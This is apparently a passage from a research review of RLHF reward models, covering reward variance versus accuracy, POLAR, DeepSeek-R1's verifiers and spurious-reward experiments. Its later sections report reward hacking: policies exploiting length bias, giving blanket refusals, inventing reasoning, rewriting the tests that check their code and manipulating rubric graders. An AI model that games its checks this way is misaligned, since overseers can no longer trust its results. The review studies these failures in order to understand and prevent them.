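The Fudan group had already concluded in Part I that accuracy is not a sufficient test of a reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that a less accurate reward model can train a better policy. They saved reward models at many stages of training, with accuracies from 44 to 77 percent, and used them to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions. The best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness all came from moderately accurate reward models.

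The result is weaker than it sounds because the three other reward models that judged the policies had accuracies of 70, 78 and 71 percent, barely higher than those of the best reward models under test, and the experiments used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting. They also found that for relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones, though the opposite was true for factuality.

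Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why this variability matters. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure these gaps by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

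Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy. If $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

Suppose a policy writes one of three answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the correct order, and uses the rest of its scale only for answers the policy almost never writes. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which puts the second and third in the wrong order. The first model is more accurate, but the variance of its scores for these answers is 2,500 times smaller, so its lower bound on training time is about 14 times higher.

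Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models that ranked the policy's own answers with 59 to 66 percent accuracy. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate model by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the five trained models worked better than the true reward.

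Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy correlated at −0.40. Much of that negative correlation comes from the sixth model, which had perfect accuracy but very low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Variance therefore affects how fast the policy improves, and accuracy affects how much it can improve before reward hacking sets in. This supports the Fudan claim about an upper limit but complicates it, because variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In further experiments, the best of four public reward models differed between policies. The theory also gives a reason for MetaRM, which widens the score gaps between the current policy's answers.

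The Fudan group had tried to improve on accuracy tests with its own benchmark. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), including Zhang, collected more than 18,000 preference pairs across 49 kinds of request. They added a harder test in which the reward model must score the best answer above each of several worse ones. RMB rankings predicted how well reward models would pick the best of five answers, while RewardBench rankings predicted this poorly.

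Zhang and colleagues did not check RMB against PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable. This is a serious gap, because Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, so testing RMB that way cannot reveal the problem of low reward variance. One encouraging case is a model that ranked 18th of 19 on RMB and appears to be the 13-billion-parameter reward model that Ivison and colleagues trained on extra datasets. Their model had the highest RewardBench score of the four they trained but produced the worst PPO policy.

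### The group's own work on the optimizer

Zhang and his colleagues also worked on the policy side. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) addresses PPO's tendency to exploit easy rewards and neglect difficult prompts. Zheng's slides on the method give an example of the resulting reward hacking. A user asks whether they can have a peanut butter sandwich when a coworker has a peanut allergy, and the model replies that it does not understand the question, the same reply it gave to every harmful prompt.

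The method adds a classifier to the critic, which sorts the policy's answers into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible. A return is the total reward from a given point onward. The policy then maximizes its expected return minus a penalty for the difference between the groups:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), R_2(\theta)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual PPO objective, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' returns, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL penalty is strongest for answers likely to belong to the high-return group, where the authors expect reward hacking, and weaker for difficult ones, where the policy has more to gain from exploring.

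Human annotators compared this policy with DPO and with PPO using an ordinary KL penalty. Each cell gives the new method's win, tie and loss percentages.

| Opponent | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 39 / 36 / 26 | 29 / 61 / 11 | 37 / 43 / 20 |
| DPO | 31 / 43 / 27 | 30 / 56 / 13 | 32 / 46 / 22 |

The method achieved these gains without fixing the reward model. In GPT-4's judgments, its win rate against PPO with a KL penalty exceeded its loss rate by 15 points on harmful prompts and 23 on helpfulness prompts. The corresponding leads for label smoothing in Part II were 62 and 8. The comparison is rough because the papers set up their baselines separately, but it suggests that whether the reward or the optimizer matters more depends on the task. Correcting labels helped much more with harmful prompts, and changing the optimizer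 may have helped more with helpfulness.

The KL penalty can also matter as much as a repaired reward model. In the summarization test by Shen and colleagues, adding the penalty gave PPO a win rate of 58 percent. On dialogue, their length-corrected reward model had a win rate of 60 percent against ordinary PPO, according to GPT-4. The penalty here protects against a faulty reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes its role in the same way.

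Group invariant learning does more than protect against an inaccurate reward. When Zheng and colleagues kept the variable KL penalty but removed the penalty on differences between groups, the advantage over PPO on harmful prompts almost disappeared, with 31 percent wins and 30 percent losses. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the policy do well on difficult prompts, which could help even if the reward were accurate.

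Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, with Zhang and Huang among the authors, go further from the earlier position. They argue that training often cannot correct errors in the reward, and that improving the critic works better than improving the reward model. The critic matters because PPO reinforces each token according to its advantage, which it builds from terms of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

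where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of future reward from the text so far, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A noisy reward distorts the advantages, but the critic gives an estimate at every token and can offset some of the error. VRPO limits how much information about the input the critic can use, which should filter out irrelevant details. It also adds a training loss based on word prediction, to keep the critic attentive to meaning.

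The researchers created noisy rewards by having a model answer each math or science question five times and treating the majority answer as correct. They then trained policies on these labels and averaged each policy's accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | 14.4 | 35.2 |
| PPO | 20.6 | 34.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.7 | 36.6 |
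| VRPO | 25.1 | 38.1 |

GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO are optimizers that don't use a critic. On the weaker model, the choice of optimizer changed results by more than 10 points, about as much as the choice of dataset did for Ivison and colleagues. VRPO's improvement is less certain, because most of its 2.7-point gain over the starting model comes from AIME 2024, a 30-question math competition on which it solved seven problems instead of two.

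Zhu and colleagues also applied their changes to a reward model for dialogue and report that this helped less than changing the critic, but the paper's dialogue figures are inconsistent. In those experiments, answers stayed at a stable length under VRPO but grew much longer under PPO and GRPO, which exploited the reward model's length bias. This fits the group's earlier view that the reward is faulty, but the fix here is a change to the optimizer. The main math and science comparison has no run that uses verified answers as the reward, so it cannot show whether a better critic could replace a better reward.

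## Rule-based verifiers and pre-trained reward models

When a math problem has a known answer, a rule-based verifier can judge the policy's solution without a reward model. The verifier is an ordinary program that compares the final result with the known answer. For coding tasks, it can run the submitted code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This approach avoids the faults in learned reward models that the Fudan researchers were trying to repair.

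### DeepSeek's choice

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such verifiers on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and GRPO computed the advantage of answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards of the whole group:

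$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. This is the extreme case of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied, and it can happen even with a perfect verifier. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

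DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. They also wanted to avoid the extra resources and complexity involved in retraining a reward model, as MetaRM requires. They shared the Fudan group's diagnosis but removed the reward model for reasoning tasks instead of repairing it.

For general tasks, however, DeepSeek did use reward models to train the final R1 model. For the helpfulness reward model, it had its earlier model V3 judge each pair of answers four times in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in quality. It also kept chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall. These choices of data address two faults the Fudan group described, unreliable labels and length bias. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe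 or unsafe.

Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming contests fell.

That second stage raised the score on AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. The reward models probably contributed much of the improvement on open-ended tasks, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because language models judge the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek had created its preference pairs with Arena-Hard's prompt format. The researchers acknowledge that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and hope that a robust reward model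 will become available.

### How POLAR works

In July 2025, Dou, Liu and colleagues at Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory, including Zhang and Huang, proposed a pre-trained reward model in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They argue that rule-based verifiers work only where a program can check the answer, and that the rules for writing or translation would be too complicated to write in advance. Ordinary reward models can score such answers but need many human labels. POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, therefore begins with telling whether the same language model wrote two texts, a task that needs no human labels.

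The idea comes from the formula behind DPO's implicit reward, in which the reward measures how the best policy differs from the starting policy. The researchers reason that a model trained to detect differences between policies in general should need few human labels to become a useful reward model.

The method has three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** One language model continues a piece of text twice, giving $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another continues it once, giving $b$. The reward model learns to score the pair from the same model higher.
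2. **Fine-tuning.** People rank three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference answer, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst when it compares each with the reference.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO trains the policy, and the reward model scores each of its answers by comparison with a reference answer to the same prompt.

The first two stages both use the Bradley–Terry loss. For a text opening $x$, the pre-training version is

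$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

For fine-tuning, the best answer replaces $a_1$, the second-best $a_2$ and the worst $b$.

POLAR's pre-training texts came from 184 language models, 78 of them checkpoints of a single model. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 hours on the same type of GPU to turn its base model into R1-Zero and R1. POLAR reduces the need for human labels but takes a lot of computing, even without counting the computing used to generate the texts.

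The third stage used 1.25 million prompts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 generated the reference answers, so this stage depended on stronger models rather than human annotators.

One of the paper's examples shows how POLAR differs from a verifier. The question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a short sentence giving the correct number, three. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.69, a rewording −1.34, and a correct answer that first listed the letters −6.48. A short answer with the wrong number scored −9.52. The order is sensible, but the correct answer that listed the letters scored more than 7 points below the exact copy, whereas a verifier would give all three correct answers the same reward. The reference is also always the best of the three answers in fine-tuning, so the reward model isn't trained to recognize an answer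 that improves on it.

### What produced POLAR's gains

On pairs of answers to science and engineering questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR picked the one people preferred 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings. Most of that gain came from the reference answers, since a version with references but no POLAR pre-training reached 77.4 percent. These percentages fit a test of 84 questions, in which case the two versions would differ by only three answers. Even a general-purpose OpenAI model that measures text similarity scored 72.9 percent by comparing each answer with the reference.

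Dou and colleagues then trained each of four policies with different reward models and tested them on 20 benchmarks. POLAR produced the highest average score for all four. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with POLAR and to 49.6 with WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model from Alibaba's Qwen group.

WorldPM takes a different approach to scaling by using far more preference data. Its first author, Binghai Wang, was also the first author of Part II. The model was trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums, then on 100,000 from UltraFeedback. Across the four policies, it gave averages between 0.2 and about 2 points higher than Skywork-Reward-27B, which was trained on 80,000 curated pairs. The two models also differ in size and in the language models they started from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data. Still, the gain is small for nearly 190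 times as many pairs, which fits the slow, logarithmic benefit of more comparisons that Aouad and colleagues derived.

POLAR's scaling results cover models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size lowered the loss by about 3 percent. This loss measures how well the reward model distinguishes between language models, so it does not directly predict how good a trained policy will be.

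An experiment with the InternLM3-8B policy tests the parts of the method separately. The table gives each 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on human preferences and the average benchmark score of the policy trained with it.

| Training | Reward-model accuracy | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 56.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | – | 56.4 |
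| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 70.8% | 59.7 |
| PPO with reference answers, no POLAR pre-training | 76.5% | 60.8 |
| PPO with full POLAR | 76.3% | 63.2 |

Imitating the reference answers gave no overall improvement, so access to stronger models' answers cannot by itself explain the result. Of the 6.7-point gain from full POLAR, 3.2 points come from using an ordinary reward model, 1.0 from adding the references, and 2.4 from pre-training. This is good evidence for the Fudan claim, because the reward model changed while the policy and the optimizer stayed the same.

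The results also confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Pre-training made no real difference to accuracy but clearly improved the policy. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter versions of POLAR had similar accuracies (74.0 and 76.3 percent), but the Llama policy scored 52.7 with the smaller and 56.3 with the larger. Most of the accuracy test came from RMB, the group's own benchmark, so accuracy on it did not reflect differences that mattered in PPO. One possible reason is that pre-training changed the size of the gaps between scores.

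None of the experiments includes a rule-based verifier, although the 20 benchmarks contain math and coding problems with checkable answers. POLAR raised InternLM3's average from 83.1 to 85.2 on the two math benchmarks and from 24.1 to 37.4 on general open-ended tasks, so it helped most where verifiers are hardest to build. However, language models judge many of the open-ended answers and may favour a style learned from GPT-4o and similar models.

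### Gains from random rewards

A verifier makes accurate rewards easy to give, but some experiments have raised doubts about whether accuracy matters at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| The policy earned a reward when | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
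|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a wrong answer that had been the most common | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But when Shao and colleagues tried the random and incorrect rewards on Llama and OLMo models, performance mostly stayed flat or fell. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

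Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a bias in how GRPO clips its updates. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and limits the ratio, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2. Within these limits, random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward push and leaves the downward one, and below the lower limit it does the reverse. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 cannot reach its upper limit, which would be a probability of 1.02, so the bias can only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do.

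One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to reason by writing code without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent, so writing code more often could plausibly raise the score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a different main cause in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: Qwen had probably seen the test problems during pre-training. The work is mostly from Fudan, and Qi Zhang is its last author. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Neither model completed any problem exactly on a newer set.

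They also found that the official chat template had made Qwen's starting accuracy look too low. Before reinforcement learning, the model did much better on MATH-500 without the template, and training mostly brought the templated version up to that level.

For a test without leaked problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. The exact answers often had many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost always have been zero. They used a graded reward instead:

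$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's answer, $b$ the correct one, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is about 8,586, an answer off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and one off by 100 earns about 0.49.

The researchers trained the policy on 700 expressions and tested it on 300, separately for five-step and ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and passed the best result from 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance.

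This experiment supports the view that the policy needs an accurate reward to learn something new. But it changed the problem type and the form of the reward as well as removing leaked test data, so it does not prove that leakage caused the MATH-500 gains. Leakage and clipping are also compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens memorized answers because the model already assigns them a high probability.

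Later work has not settled the cause of these gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes them to memorized answers, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent, so large gains are not confined to Qwen. The training prompts consisted of an instruction to solve a math problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. This training could not teach the model to solve particular problems, though it could make an existing ability easier to use.

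*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, treats the question as open and warns that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. The tests on newer problems are more informative about the Fudan claim, and correct rewards did best on those problems in both studies. But the tests compare correct rewards with very poor ones, so they don't show how much a policy would gain from a slightly more accurate reward.

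### How policies exploit verifiers and graders

A verifier can be accurate about the final answer and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from the Fudan NLP group, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a loss of information. People want answers to be truthful, well reasoned and safe, among other things, but every reward reduces these qualities to a simple score. A policy that guesses the right number and invents a supporting argument can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem properly. Huang and Gui co-wrote the survey, but Zhang did not.

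The survey extends the group's earlier argument from learned reward models to every kind of evaluator. Policies exploit reward models by giving long or flattering answers, and they exploit verifiers by using memorized patterns and made-up reasoning. A policy acting as a software agent can also rewrite the tests meant to check its code. Better preference data would not prevent this, because the problem is the policy's access to the tests.

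The policy's abilities affect how much damage such weaknesses cause. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a policy too weak to produce answers that fool a verifier cannot learn to exploit it. In one experiment covered by the review, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A verifier that seems reliable with one policy may therefore fail with another.

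Developers can use a language model to grade tasks that no program can check. Such a generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. DeepSeek used one to select some of R1's supervised training data. V3 received a question, a reference answer and a new answer, wrote an analysis, and marked the new answer correct or incorrect. Like POLAR, this method uses a reference, but a prompted language model makes the judgement and gives a verdict instead of a closeness score.

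A rubric makes the grader's task more specific by listing what a good answer to the prompt should contain. The reward can then be the share of these criteria that the answer meets. The grader must still decide whether the answer meets each one, and Dou and colleagues argue that generative reward models inherit the biases of their underlying language models. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings in which policies can manipulate the judge, hide errors or satisfy only some of the requirements.
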